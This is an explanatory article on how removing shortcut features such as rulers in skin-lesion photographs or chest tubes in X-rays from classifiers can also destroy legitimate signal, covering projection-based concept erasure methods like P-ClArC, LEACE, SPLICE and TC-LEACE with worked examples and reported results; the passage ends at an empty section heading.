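# What is lost when a correlated shortcut is removed from a model

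## How a shortcut can carry real information

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but that the model should not rely on for its intended purpose. The label is the answer the model learns to give for each example, such as "melanoma" or "not melanoma" for a photograph of a skin lesion. Developers who find a shortcut usually try to remove its influence. If the shortcut is related to information that the model was right to use, removing it can destroy that information too.

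Rulers in photographs of skin lesions are a common example. Dermatologists photograph lesions through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier, and sometimes lay a small ruler beside the lesion to record its size. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, found ruler marks in 3,445 of the 25,331 images in ISIC 2019, a public collection that many researchers use to train skin-cancer models. Attia and Mukherjee (2026) observe in *CAMEO*, without giving a count, that clinicians tend to measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers appear more often beside malignant ones. A model can therefore gain accuracy by detecting rulers. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* mentions a skin-cancer network that did this.

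Rulers, ink marks, timestamps and the dark corners that some lenses produce are artifacts, meaning visible by-products of how people collected the data. An artifact can serve as a shortcut only if it is related to the label. The opposite of a shortcut is legitimate signal, which is information that the model's intended use permits and that still predicts the label where the model will be used. A correction is any change to data, training or model meant to stop the model from using a shortcut. If the correction also destroys legitimate signal, that damage is called collateral loss, and it worsens performance on the main task, which is the prediction the model is meant to make.

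### Three ties between a ruler and valid evidence

A ruler can provide valid information about a lesion's size. Size is a standard criterion for judging a lesion, and DermNet's *Artificial intelligence* gives the usual threshold: malignant lesions are generally more than 6 mm across. A close-up photograph has no fixed scale, so a small mole and a large melanoma can fill the same share of the frame unless a ruler's marks show the difference. *GraphDerm* (2025) describes a classifier designed to use this information, with one component that detects rulers and another that estimates the physical scale of the image. A model that detects only the presence of a ruler, without using its marks, picks up the clinician's suspicion but gets no information about size.

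A ruler can also co-occur with valid features in the data, even if its marks are too blurred to read. Much of what worries a clinician is visible in the photograph, such as an asymmetrical outline, an uneven border, several colours, or an irregular pigment network. *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2020) defines the pigment network as interconnected pigmented lines that form a grid. If these features prompt clinicians to measure a lesion, photographs with rulers will contain more of them than photographs without. Anyone who compares the two sets to isolate "ruler" will then also pick up some irregular pigment.

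The remaining tie lies inside the model. A neural network passes an image through successive layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. A list of 512 numbers is a point in a space of 512 dimensions, and researchers often find that a concept, meaning a property people can name and label, corresponds roughly to a direction in that space. To estimate the direction for "ruler", they feed the network images with and without rulers and compute the direction that leads from the second group of activations to the first. The result is a concept activation vector, or CAV. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, measure the overlap between two such vectors *a* and *b* by the cosine of the angle between them:

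cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two directions are the same, 0 that they are at a right angle, and −1 that they are opposite. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that someone can change one feature without changing the other only if their directions are at a right angle. Its examples come from word embeddings, which represent words as points in a similar space. Subtracting "man" from "doctor" and adding "woman" gives a point near "nurse", because the direction for gender overlaps with the one for profession.

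Such overlap often arises because concepts occur together in the data. Erogullari and colleagues computed CAVs for attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and found that concepts which often appear together, such as "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open", had closely aligned vectors. When they added a penalty that pushed the vectors towards right angles, the vectors still separated images with a concept from images without it almost as well as before. This suggests that part of the overlap comes from how researchers estimate the directions, and that a better estimate could avoid it. Other overlap may be harder to avoid. For instance, toxic text usually has negative sentiment, so the two properties are hard to separate in any representation.

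A related tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it for the main task. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) used a skin-cancer network whose training images did not contain a particular artifact, a pasted-in microscope lens. They audited the network on image sets in which the lens was increasingly correlated with melanoma. The probe's score for the lens rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total across all audited concepts, although the network could not have learned to rely on the lens. A developer who took this score as evidence of reliance would try to correct a fault the model did not have, and any harm to the main task would bring no benefit.

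### Hurdles and zebra stripes

The same problem occurs outside medicine. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined an image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. They computed heatmaps of the pixels behind each decision and grouped the heatmaps automatically. The classifier responded to the horse and rider in some images, to wooden hurdles and similar riding equipment in others, and in others to a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the "horse" decision, and pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

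Removing the source tag loses nothing useful, but removing the hurdle might, as *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) discusses. Suppose a network must tell horses from zebras and a developer deletes the direction that represents "hurdle". Hurdles have bars, so this direction may overlap with the one for "stripes", which distinguish zebras from horses. The correction would then fix a fault in how the network recognises horses but make it worse at recognising zebras. Estimating the direction more accurately would solve only part of the problem. Even a perfectly isolated "stripes" direction could be a shortcut for one class and a legitimate signal for another, and a correction applied to every image would remove it for both.

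The example is an illustration. Bareeva and colleagues ran their experiments on synthetic birds and skin lesions, and the classifier that used hurdles in 2019 was an older type built on Fisher vectors (statistical summaries of small image patches), not a deep network. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) provides some indirect support for the overlap. In that paper, a deep network that had learned to pick out horses also gave high scores to bars, grids and fences. That observation comes from a few heatmaps from one model, and it concerns barred objects, not striped animals.

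### Legitimacy depends on purpose and place of use

Whether a ruler or a hurdle is a shortcut depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, gives the example of classifying photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. The water in the background is a shortcut if the task is to classify the birds by their own characteristics, but if the task is to classify them by habitat, the water is the relevant feature and the bird's appearance is the spurious one. The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those created by how the data was collected. Waterbirds really do spend more time near water, but if a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures in a dataset, there is no reason to expect that correlation elsewhere. The correlation with hurdles is of the first kind, and the one with source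 tags is of the second.

In a hospital where dermatologists measure suspicious lesions before photographing them, a ruler in the picture will predict malignancy for as long as the habit lasts. Whether a model should use it depends on what the hospital wants. A tool that ranks patients for urgent appointments might reasonably take the dermatologist's suspicion into account, but a tool meant to give an independent second opinion should not, because it would repeat the dermatologist's own opinion. In a phone app for home use, there may be no rulers, or users may add one to every picture, and either way a ruler's presence doesn't help predict malignancy. The ruler's marks still provide a valid scale in all of these settings, as long as a ruler is in the picture and the model can read it.

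Researchers do not agree on what makes a correlation spurious. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) analysed 287 papers and found four criteria, with some papers using more than one. The most common, in 44% of the papers, was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data. Another 36% appealed to relevance to the task and 28% to harm, while the least common criterion was that a person would not use the correlation. The same feature can pass one test and fail another. The ruler in the hospital generalises well to next year's patients but is irrelevant to a second opinion. Using context is not in itself a fault. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for this problem, notes that people rely on context too, and treats a spurious feature as harmful once it is enough to make a model predict a class when the object is absent. A network cannot learn which features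 are legitimate from its training data alone, because a watermark and a horse's head may predict the label equally well. The developer has to decide, and a wrong decision will produce a loss however precisely the correction works.

### Where a correction acts

Some corrections change the input. A developer crops out the edge of the photograph where the ruler lies, or masks the ruler's pixels. Wegley and colleagues made masks for ISIC 2019 that mark rulers, hair, ink and dark corners pixel by pixel. Masking the ruler leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, but it also removes the scale. Clinicians' ink marks sometimes lie on the lesion itself, so masking them also hides tissue.

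Other methods change the data or the training. Rebalancing selects or reweights the training images so that rulers appear equally often beside benign and malignant lesions, which usually means discarding some images or giving them little weight. A penalty adds a term to the quantity that training minimises, and this term grows when the prediction depends on the ruler. Attia and Mukherjee replaced the skin around each lesion with synthetic skin of varying tone and retrained the classifier, so that the background no longer predicted the diagnosis. They report that accuracy held steady and that errors driven by the background fell by nearly a factor of four. However, their method outlines each lesion automatically, and its outlines matched those of dermatologists only loosely, with an overlap score of 0.422 out of 1. The synthetic skin could therefore cover part of a lesion's border, which is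 itself diagnostic evidence.

A correction can also act on the activations of a trained model. It usually does this by projection, a linear operation that removes the part of an activation lying along chosen directions, such as the CAV for "ruler", before the later layers compute the answer. Projection takes little compute because it needs no retraining. In its standard form, it applies to every image, including clean samples, the inputs that do not contain the artifact. A photograph of a lesion without a ruler needs no correction, but its activation still loses whatever else the network had stored along that direction.

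### Why a fall in test accuracy is ambiguous

Developers usually judge a correction by accuracy on a test set, which often comes from the same source as the training data and so contains the same shortcut. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) observes that models built on such cues do well on their own test sets and fail in the real world. Part of the original accuracy therefore had no value outside the test set, and a successful correction should reduce it. Accuracy also falls when a correction removes useful information along with the shortcut, and developers can't distinguish the two losses from overall accuracy alone.

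This invented example divides 1,000 test images into subgroups by label and concept value. One subgroup, for instance, contains malignant lesions photographed with a ruler. The last three columns give the number of correct answers.

| Subgroup | Images | Before correction | After correction A | After correction B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, ruler | 300 | 285 | 240 | 270 |
| Malignant, no ruler | 200 | 140 | 160 | 125 |
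| Benign, ruler | 100 | 60 | 84 | 55 |
| Benign, no ruler | 400 | 380 | 336 | 370 |
| All | 1,000 | 865 | 820 | 820 |

Both corrections lower accuracy from 86.5% to 82.0%. After correction A, the model recognises 80% of malignant lesions with or without a ruler, and 84% of benign ones. It does worse where the ruler used to help and better where the ruler used to mislead, as expected when a model gives up a shortcut. After correction B, it does worse in every subgroup and the ruler still affects its predictions. It recognises 90% of malignant lesions with a ruler and 62.5% of those without. Lost shortcut accuracy cannot easily explain that pattern, because the shortcut never helped the model recognise malignant lesions without a ruler.

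Correction A may also have caused some collateral loss. Measuring it requires an estimate of the accuracy that is possible without the shortcut, which can come from a reference model trained on data in which the artifact and the label are unrelated. If a reference model answered 850 of these images correctly, then of the net 45 correct answers lost under correction A, about 15 would be shortcut accuracy and about 30 collateral loss. If it answered 820 correctly, the whole loss would be shortcut accuracy.

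## Theory: what a linear projection removes besides its target

The simplest projection deletes a single direction from a network's activations. Bareeva and colleagues give this formula for it, under the name P-ClArC (Projective Class Artifact Compensation):

h(*a*) = *a* − *v* *v*ᵀ(*a* − *z*)

Here *a* is an image's activation at a chosen layer, *v* is the CAV for the artifact, scaled to length 1, and *z* is the mean activation of clean samples. The product *v*ᵀ(*a* − *z*) measures how far the image lies from the average clean sample along the artifact's direction. The formula multiplies *v* by this number and subtracts the result from *a*. Afterwards, every image has the same value along *v* as the average clean sample, whether or not it shows a ruler. The parts of the activation at right angles to *v* don't change. To remove several artifacts at once, developers delete the subspace spanned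 by the artifacts' CAVs.

The formula assumes that adding the artifact to an image moves its activation along *v*, and that clean samples do not vary along *v* because the network represents all other concepts at right angles to it. If both assumptions were true, the correction would undo the artifact's effect and leave clean samples unchanged, since *v*ᵀ(*a* − *z*) would be zero for them.

Bareeva and colleagues write that these conditions rarely hold in practice. To check the direction of *v*, they pasted light reflections onto photographs of skin lesions and recorded how the activations of a ResNet18 network changed. They then compared this change with CAVs estimated from ordinary photographs with and without reflections. The cosine similarity was 0.47 for one estimation method and 0.33 for another. CAVs estimated from pairs of images that differed only in the reflection reached 0.62 at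 best. Much of what the correction deletes is therefore not the artifact, and it can include task features that co-occur with the artifact.

### How much of the task direction disappears

Suppose the later layers compute a task score *u*ᵀ*a*, where *u* is a direction of length 1 that points towards "malignant". Suppose also that *z* has no component along *v*, and take a clean sample whose activation is exactly *u*, so that its score is 1. If the cosine between *u* and *v* is ρ, the correction subtracts ρ*v* from the activation, and the new score is

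*u*ᵀ(*u* − ρ*v*) = 1 − ρ²

Although the photograph contains no ruler, its score falls from 1 to 0.64 at a cosine of 0.6, and to 0.19 at a cosine of 0.9.

In general, the score changes by −ρ*v*ᵀ(*a* − *z*), so the loss varies between images, and a lesion whose score comes entirely from features orthogonal to *v* loses nothing. The average score of clean samples also stays the same, but the projection removes part of the difference between clean lesions, which the classifier needs to tell them apart.

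Shrinking every score by the same factor would not change the answers of a classifier with its threshold at zero. The correction does harm because it shrinks the signal more than the noise. If the activations contain random noise of equal size in every direction, the correction multiplies the signal by 1 − ρ² but the noise by only √(1 − ρ²), so the signal-to-noise ratio falls to √(1 − ρ²) of its original value.

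A different linear map could delete *v* and leave *u* intact. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) proves that such a map exists whenever the two directions are not parallel, but that it must stretch some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). The stretching also amplifies noise. In the example with equal noise in every direction, the map restores the score to 1 without improving the signal-to-noise ratio.

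| Cosine between *u* and *v* | Score after projection | Signal-to-noise ratio, relative to original | Stretching needed to keep *u* intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 2.29 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | impossible |

Samanta and colleagues also measured the extreme case, in which they placed two features, A and B, in exactly opposite directions. They built 30 small networks that compress 16 features, including A and B, into four numbers and then reconstruct them. Across these networks, deleting B's direction raised the mean squared error in reconstructing A from 0.020 to 0.046.

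### Linear guardedness and LEACE

A CAV is only an estimate, so deleting it does not guarantee that the concept is gone. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) uses a stricter requirement, linear guardedness. Activations linearly guard a concept if no linear classifier can predict the concept from them better than a constant guess. This must hold for every convex loss, a class of error measures that includes the usual ones for training classifiers.

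They proved that linear guardedness is equivalent to two simpler conditions: the mean activation is the same with and without the concept, and every component of the activation has zero covariance with the concept label. Equal means guarantee guardedness because, under a convex loss, a linear classifier can never do better on average than it would if each activation were replaced with the mean of its group. If the group means are equal, the classifier would then receive the same input every time and could only make a constant prediction. The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and *MANCE* (2026) notes that a nonlinear one can still use differences in how the two groups spread around their means.

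For a concept that is either present or absent, the covariance between activation and concept points along the difference between the two group means. Any linear correction that achieves guardedness must delete this direction. If the concept is the presence of a ruler, the correction also deletes any signal for irregular pigment that the direction contains because such pigment is more common in photographs with rulers.

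Guardedness determines what a projection must delete, but not where the projected points end up. Spectral attribute removal (SAL), an earlier method, projects at a right angle to the deleted direction. For a concept with two values, this is equivalent to the basic correction with the difference in means as *v*. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) instead uses the projection that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance. It first whitens the activations, rescaling them so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in all directions, then projects at a right angle and reverses the rescaling.

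For example, suppose each activation consists of two numbers, *a*₁ and *a*₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Suppose also that only *a*₁ covaries with the ruler label. SAL sets *a*₁ to zero, which gives a mean squared change of 1. LEACE replaces *a*₁ with its predicted value given *a*₂, 0.8*a*₂, which reduces the mean squared change to 0.36.

This smaller change can matter a lot in a network with frozen weights. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the input to every layer of several language models. They measured the damage in bits per byte of text, where higher is worse. LLaMA 7B scored 0.69 both before the change and after they deleted random subspaces of the same size. It scored 1.73 after LEACE and 3.24 after SAL. Both methods delete the directions that covary with the concept, so Belrose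 and colleagues attribute the larger increase under SAL to damage to other useful features. A developer who had used only SAL would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

LEACE keeps the overall change small, but it does not take the main task into account, so the change can still fall on the features that matter most for that task. In the networks with opposed features, Samanta and colleagues found that LEACE raised the error for A to 0.044, almost as much as plain deletion did.

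### SPLICE keeps the covariance with the task label

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, added the main task to the problem. Their method is SPLICE, which later papers call SPLINCE. It looks for a projection *P* that satisfies two constraints, where *c* is the concept label and *y* the task label:

*P* Cov(*a*, *c*) = 0

*P* Cov(*a*, *y*) = Cov(*a*, *y*)

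The upper equation, the kernel constraint, ensures linear guardedness by setting the covariance with the concept to zero. The lower equation, the range constraint, leaves the covariance with the task label unchanged. Among projections that meet both constraints, SPLICE chooses the one that changes the activations least.

No such projection exists if the two covariances share a direction. With a binary concept and a binary task, this happens when the vectors Cov(*a*, *c*) and Cov(*a*, *y*) are parallel, because *P* would have to both delete and preserve the same vector. In the skin-lesion example, the difference between the average malignant and benign activations would have to be parallel to the difference between the average activations for photographs with and without rulers. With more than two classes, it happens when any nonzero linear combination of the task covariances equals a linear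 combination of the concept covariances. If the directions are close but distinct, a solution exists, but it has to stretch the activations, as in the right-hand column of the table above.

### The deleted subspace fixes the loss

Theorem 2 in the SPLICE paper limits SPLICE's apparent advantage over LEACE in preserving task information. The theorem applies when a developer refits the last layer on the projected activations without regularization, the penalty that discourages large weights. If that layer uses the activations only through a weighted sum, as logistic regression does, and the training loss has a single minimum, then all projections that delete the same subspace lead to exactly the same predictions. SAL, LEACE and SPLICE all delete the subspace spanned by the covariance with the concept, so they are equivalent after refitting.

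The two-number example shows why. Suppose the diagnosis is also scaled to variance 1, and its covariance is 0.4 with *a*₁ and 0.2 with *a*₂. SPLICE must delete *a*₁ and preserve both covariances, so it replaces *a*₁ with 2*a*₂. The table shows what each method leaves and what a frozen last layer computes from it when each number has a weight of 0.5.

| Projection | Activation afterwards | Score from frozen layer | Covariance of score with diagnosis | Correlation of score with diagnosis |
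|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (*a*₁, *a*₂) | 0.5*a*₁ + 0.5*a*₂ | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| SAL | (0, *a*₂) | 0.5*a*₂ | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| LEACE | (0.8*a*₂, *a*₂) | 0.9*a*₂ | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| SPLICE | (2*a*₂, *a*₂) | 1.5*a*₂ | 0.30 | 0.20 |

After each projection, the activation contains only *a*₂. A refitted layer can give *a*₂ whatever weight works best, so it reaches the same answer whichever projection was used. SPLICE restores the covariance to 0.30, but only by enlarging the score, and the correlation stays at 0.20. No projection that deletes the same subspace can recover what *a*₁ contributed to the diagnosis beyond *a*₂. To reduce that loss, a developer has to delete a different subspace or change the representation before the deletion.

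The choice of projection does matter if the last layer is frozen. That layer's weights were fitted to the original activations, and the table shows that it turns the same remaining information into scores of very different sizes depending on the projection. In a real network, other features contribute to the same sum, so the size of each contribution affects the answer. Most P-ClArC-style corrections leave the last layer frozen, because developers use them to avoid retraining.

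The choice also matters if the developer refits with regularization. A penalty on large weights limits how much the refitted model can amplify a small-scale feature, and SPLICE leaves the task information at a larger scale than LEACE or SAL does. As Holstege and colleagues weakened the penalty, SPLICE's accuracy advantage over the other methods shrank until it was indistinguishable from zero.

### Tests on biographies and language models

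Holstege and colleagues tested the regularized case on Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labelled with profession and gender. The main task was to identify biographies of professors, and the concept to remove was gender. They drew training sets of 75,000 biographies, half of them of professors, and varied the correlation between profession and gender. The share of men who were professors and the share of women who were not both ranged from 50% to 90%. In the test set, gender and profession were always unrelated, so using gender could not help a classifier there.

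They fine-tuned the language model BERT on each training set, projected its last-layer activations and refitted the classifier with regularization. As the correlation grew, SPLICE increasingly outperformed LEACE and SAL in overall and worst-subgroup accuracy. At the 90% setting, LEACE preserved only 7% of the task covariance, measured by its squared length, and SAL preserved 0.1%. SPLICE preserves all of it by design. The results were similar on a smaller collection of toxic and harmless texts, where the concept was the language they were written in.

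The advantage depended on a strong correlation. On the full dataset, with 28 professions that are less closely tied to gender, the original model's accuracy was 81.3%. With the last layer frozen, accuracy was 78.4% after SAL and 81.1% after either LEACE or SPLICE. After refitting the layer, Holstege and colleagues found no statistically distinguishable difference between the methods. LEACE does very little harm when the concept and the task are only loosely related.

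The frozen case used Llama language models, which continued prompts such as "The plumber wanted that". Each profession had two scores. The stereotype score measures how strongly people associate the profession with men, and is high for "plumber". The factual score measures what the word itself conveys about gender, and is high for "waiter" but low for "waitress". Holstege and colleagues removed the stereotype score from the last layer's activations, and SPLICE also preserved the covariance with the factual score. They then estimated how much each score affected the odds of "he" over "she" as the next word. A coefficient of 15.71 means one more point on the score multiplies those odds by 15.71, and a coefficient of 1 means the score has no effect.

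| Model | Coefficient | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Factual | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | Factual | 20.20 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Factual | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

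All three methods removed most of the stereotype's influence, and even reversed it slightly. SAL also removed much of the factual influence, LEACE removed less, and SPLICE retained the most. But SPLICE still changed the model's behaviour. The factual coefficient rose from 15.71 to 24.27 in Llama 2 7B, while in Llama 3 8B it fell to 13.43. When Holstege and colleagues applied SPLICE to the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B, the coefficient reached 78.17.

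The range constraint may explain the overshoot. If stereotype and fact are correlated in the training prompts, part of the original covariance with the factual score comes from stereotypical features. SPLICE deletes these features but keeps the total covariance the same, so the remaining features have to supply the missing part, as 2*a*₂ does in the small example. In a medical model, SPLICE could therefore make the valid signs of melanoma count for more than they originally did. Whether that improves the predictions depends on how well the enlarged scores fit the frozen layers.

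Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when preserving the task covariance will beat LEACE. They chose to preserve it because it seemed intuitively related to performance on the main task. They also acknowledge that SPLICE can distort the activations, because it puts preserving the covariance ahead of keeping the change small. On WinoBias, which tests whether a language model can work out which of two people a pronoun refers to, SPLICE outperformed the other methods in two of three Llama models when applied to the last layer, but its accuracy fell as they applied it to more layers. They suggest that the task may be too large for SPLICE in this setting, since it had to preserve covariances with 40 professions at once.

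### When complete removal is the wrong target

Work from 2026 questions whether a correction should aim for linear guardedness. For example, classifiers that detect pneumothorax (collapsed lung) in chest X-rays are known to use chest tubes as a shortcut, because doctors often treat the condition by inserting one. A perfect detector would ignore the tubes, but it would still give higher scores on average to patients who have one, because more of them have a collapsed lung. Linear guardedness rules this detector out because it requires the average score to be the same with and without a tube.

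In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in general that if the concept and the task label are associated, a linear score that still distinguishes the task classes cannot have the same mean for both concept groups overall and also within each task class. They were studying privacy, with the aim of hiding who has had a tube, but the same mathematics applies to removing a shortcut.

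Their data came from CANDID-PTX, a collection of 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. About 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without, a difference of 0.77. If a pneumothorax raises the average score by 1 in both groups, the correction has to lower the score of every image with a tube by 0.77 relative to the others to make the two groups' averages equal.

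| Average score under guardedness | No pneumothorax | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| No tube | 0 | 1 |
| Tube | −0.77 | 0.23 |

Both rows now average 0.11 when weighted by how common the disease is in each group. But a patient with a collapsed lung and a tube scores only 0.23 above a healthy patient without a tube, because the correction makes the tube count as evidence against the disease when the model should ignore it.

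He and colleagues observed this effect with RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays. They applied LEACE to its output and trained new linear classifiers to detect pneumothorax. They also tested their own variant, TC-LEACE, which equalises the mean outputs for images with and without a tube, separately for patients who have pneumothorax and patients who don't. The results below are AUROC values, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. In the lower two rows, the negative images show neither a pneumothorax nor a tube.

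| Positive images | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pneumothorax, against all negatives | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax without tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Pneumothorax with tube | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |

In the row without tubes, the fall from 0.886 to 0.808 is a loss of legitimate signal rather than shortcut accuracy, because no image there contains a tube that could have helped the original classifier. In the row with tubes, some decline was expected because the tube had been helping. But the decline to 0.614 is far larger than that, since it leaves treated cases much harder to detect than untreated ones. TC-LEACE avoids most of both losses.

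The conflict also applies to SPLICE, which keeps the covariance with the task label while making the overall means equal for images with and without a tube. By the theorem, these two sets of images must then differ within at least one diagnosis group. For classifiers refitted on the chest X-rays, SPLICE's results differed from LEACE's by at most 0.009, as expected from the theorem on deleted subspaces.

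Much of the lost information was still present in a form that linear classifiers could not use. The score of a small nonlinear network trained on the same activations fell only from 0.918 to 0.897 after LEACE. A developer who can retrain nonlinear layers after the projection may therefore recover much of the loss, but this is not guaranteed.

He and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates part of the loss in AUROC before the correction is applied. It covers comparisons between images that differ in the concept, and its only inputs are the strength of the association and the original accuracy within each concept group. They tested it on 85 pairs of attributes in the CelebA portraits with four networks, and its average error was about 0.003, against an average loss of 0.011 to 0.014. On the chest X-rays, it predicted a loss of 0.146, and the measured loss was 0.128. The formula assumes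 that scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, and it greatly overestimates the loss for nonlinear classifiers.

The case for TC-LEACE is weaker than it looks from the chest X-rays alone. Across all 85 CelebA pairs, its advantage over LEACE was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It clearly reduced the loss only where the two attributes were strongly associated. It also needs examples of every combination of label and concept, and only about 170 of the chest X-rays show a tube without a pneumothorax.

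### Nonlinear erasure and entangled concepts

Other recent work studies corrections that must also prevent nonlinear classifiers from recovering the concept. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies how much information can survive if the result must be completely independent of the concept. *MUtE* (2026) builds on that work and describes the ideal case, in which the erased activation and the concept's value together determine the original activation exactly. This ideal assumes that the concept can be predicted from the original activation almost without error, which may not be true in a real network.

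When the task and the concept overlap, some loss is unavoidable even with nonlinear methods. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested this on synthetic data in which one of several known factors depended on the concept to an adjustable degree. Erasure removed almost all information about the concept at every setting. The dependent factor became harder to recover as the dependence grew, while the independent factors survived almost perfectly. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) proves that, in image generators, no method can perfectly erase a concept that is entangled with its neighbours without affecting them, and that the minimum damage grows with the entanglement.

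How much is lost also depends on how the network represents the information. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, removed concepts from language models in small steps while tracking accuracy on the main task. Accuracy fell less in more capable models, whose representations kept the concepts better separated.

Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, tried to create that separation. They measured the interference between a concept and the task as the share of recoverable task information lost when LEACE erases the concept. They then trained a transformation of the activations to reduce this interference before applying existing erasure methods. Accuracy on the worst subgroup rose by an average of 21.89 percentage points, and erasure left about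 as much of the concept as it did without the transformation. This is consistent with the theorem on deleted subspaces, because the transformation rearranges the information before the projection deletes anything.

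## Theory: when removing a feature lowers accuracy even if nothing else is damaged

A projection harms a model when it deletes valid features along with the shortcut. Removing only the shortcut could still lower accuracy, because the shortcut may itself carry information about the label.

### A ruler as evidence

In this invented example, a clinic photographs 1,000 lesions, and its staff lay a ruler beside 360 of them.

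| Photograph | Malignant | Benign | Share malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 120 | 240 | 33% |
| No ruler | 80 | 560 | 12.5% |
| All | 200 | 800 | 20% |

Suppose a lesion has an appearance that doubles the odds of malignancy. A model that ignores rulers starts from odds of 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. Doubling them gives 1 to 2, or a probability of 33%. When a ruler is present, a model that uses it starts from odds of 120 to 240, or 1 to 2, and doubling them gives even odds, or 50%. When there is no ruler, the same model gives 22%. These figures hold if appearance and ruler are independent given the diagnosis, so that malignant lesions look the same on average with or without a ruler, and so do benign ones.

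At this clinic, half of the lesions with this appearance and a ruler are malignant, so the model that uses the ruler does better. Another clinic sees the same mix of patients but photographs every lesion with a ruler. The ruler gives no information about the diagnosis there, so a lesion with this appearance has a 33% chance of being malignant, but the model that uses the ruler predicts 50%.

To quantify the difference, suppose 60% of malignant lesions and 30% of benign ones have this appearance. The table gives the mean squared error on those lesions, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for malignant, 0 for benign). It also covers another clinic, where staff lay rulers beside 40% of lesions at random.

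| Where the model works | Error when ignoring the ruler | Error when using the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Original clinic | 0.222 | 0.204 |
| Ruler beside 40% of lesions, at random | 0.222 | 0.241 |
| Ruler beside every lesion | 0.222 | 0.250 |

Removing the same feature lowers accuracy at the original clinic and raises it at the other two, although the model interprets the lesion itself equally well at all three.

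Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, derived a general formula for this cost. They studied predictions that should stay the same if a person's gender or another sensitive attribute had been different. For squared error, the lowest possible cost of ignoring an attribute *A* is

Var(*A*) × E[(E[*Y* | *U*, *A* = 1] − E[*Y* | *U*, *A* = 0])²]

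where *Y* is the label and *U* stands for everything else that determines the input. The cost is therefore high if the attribute varies a lot and changes the expected label a lot. Among the lesions in the example, 40% have a ruler at the original clinic, which gives a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The ruler changes the risk by 0.50 − 0.222 = 0.278. Multiplying 0.24 by 0.278² gives 0.0185, the gap between 0.222 and 0.204. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, the cost is the conditional mutual information I(*A*; *Y* | *U*), which measures how much the attribute tells a model about the label once it knows everything else.

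Relying on the ruler can add just as much error. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which examines models that choose an algorithm for a given problem, shows that if a feature carries no valid information where the model is used, relying on it adds an error equal to the variation it causes in the model's output. At the clinic with random rulers, this error is also 0.0185. The argument does not extend to features that keep some of their valid information in the new setting.

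All of these figures depend on the independence assumption. If clinicians decided whether to measure a lesion based only on what the photograph shows, an ideal model could ignore the ruler without losing accuracy, because the ruler would add no information beyond the lesion's appearance. The ruler adds information if the decision also reflects something outside the photograph, such as the patient's history.

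### The learner's bias when data are few

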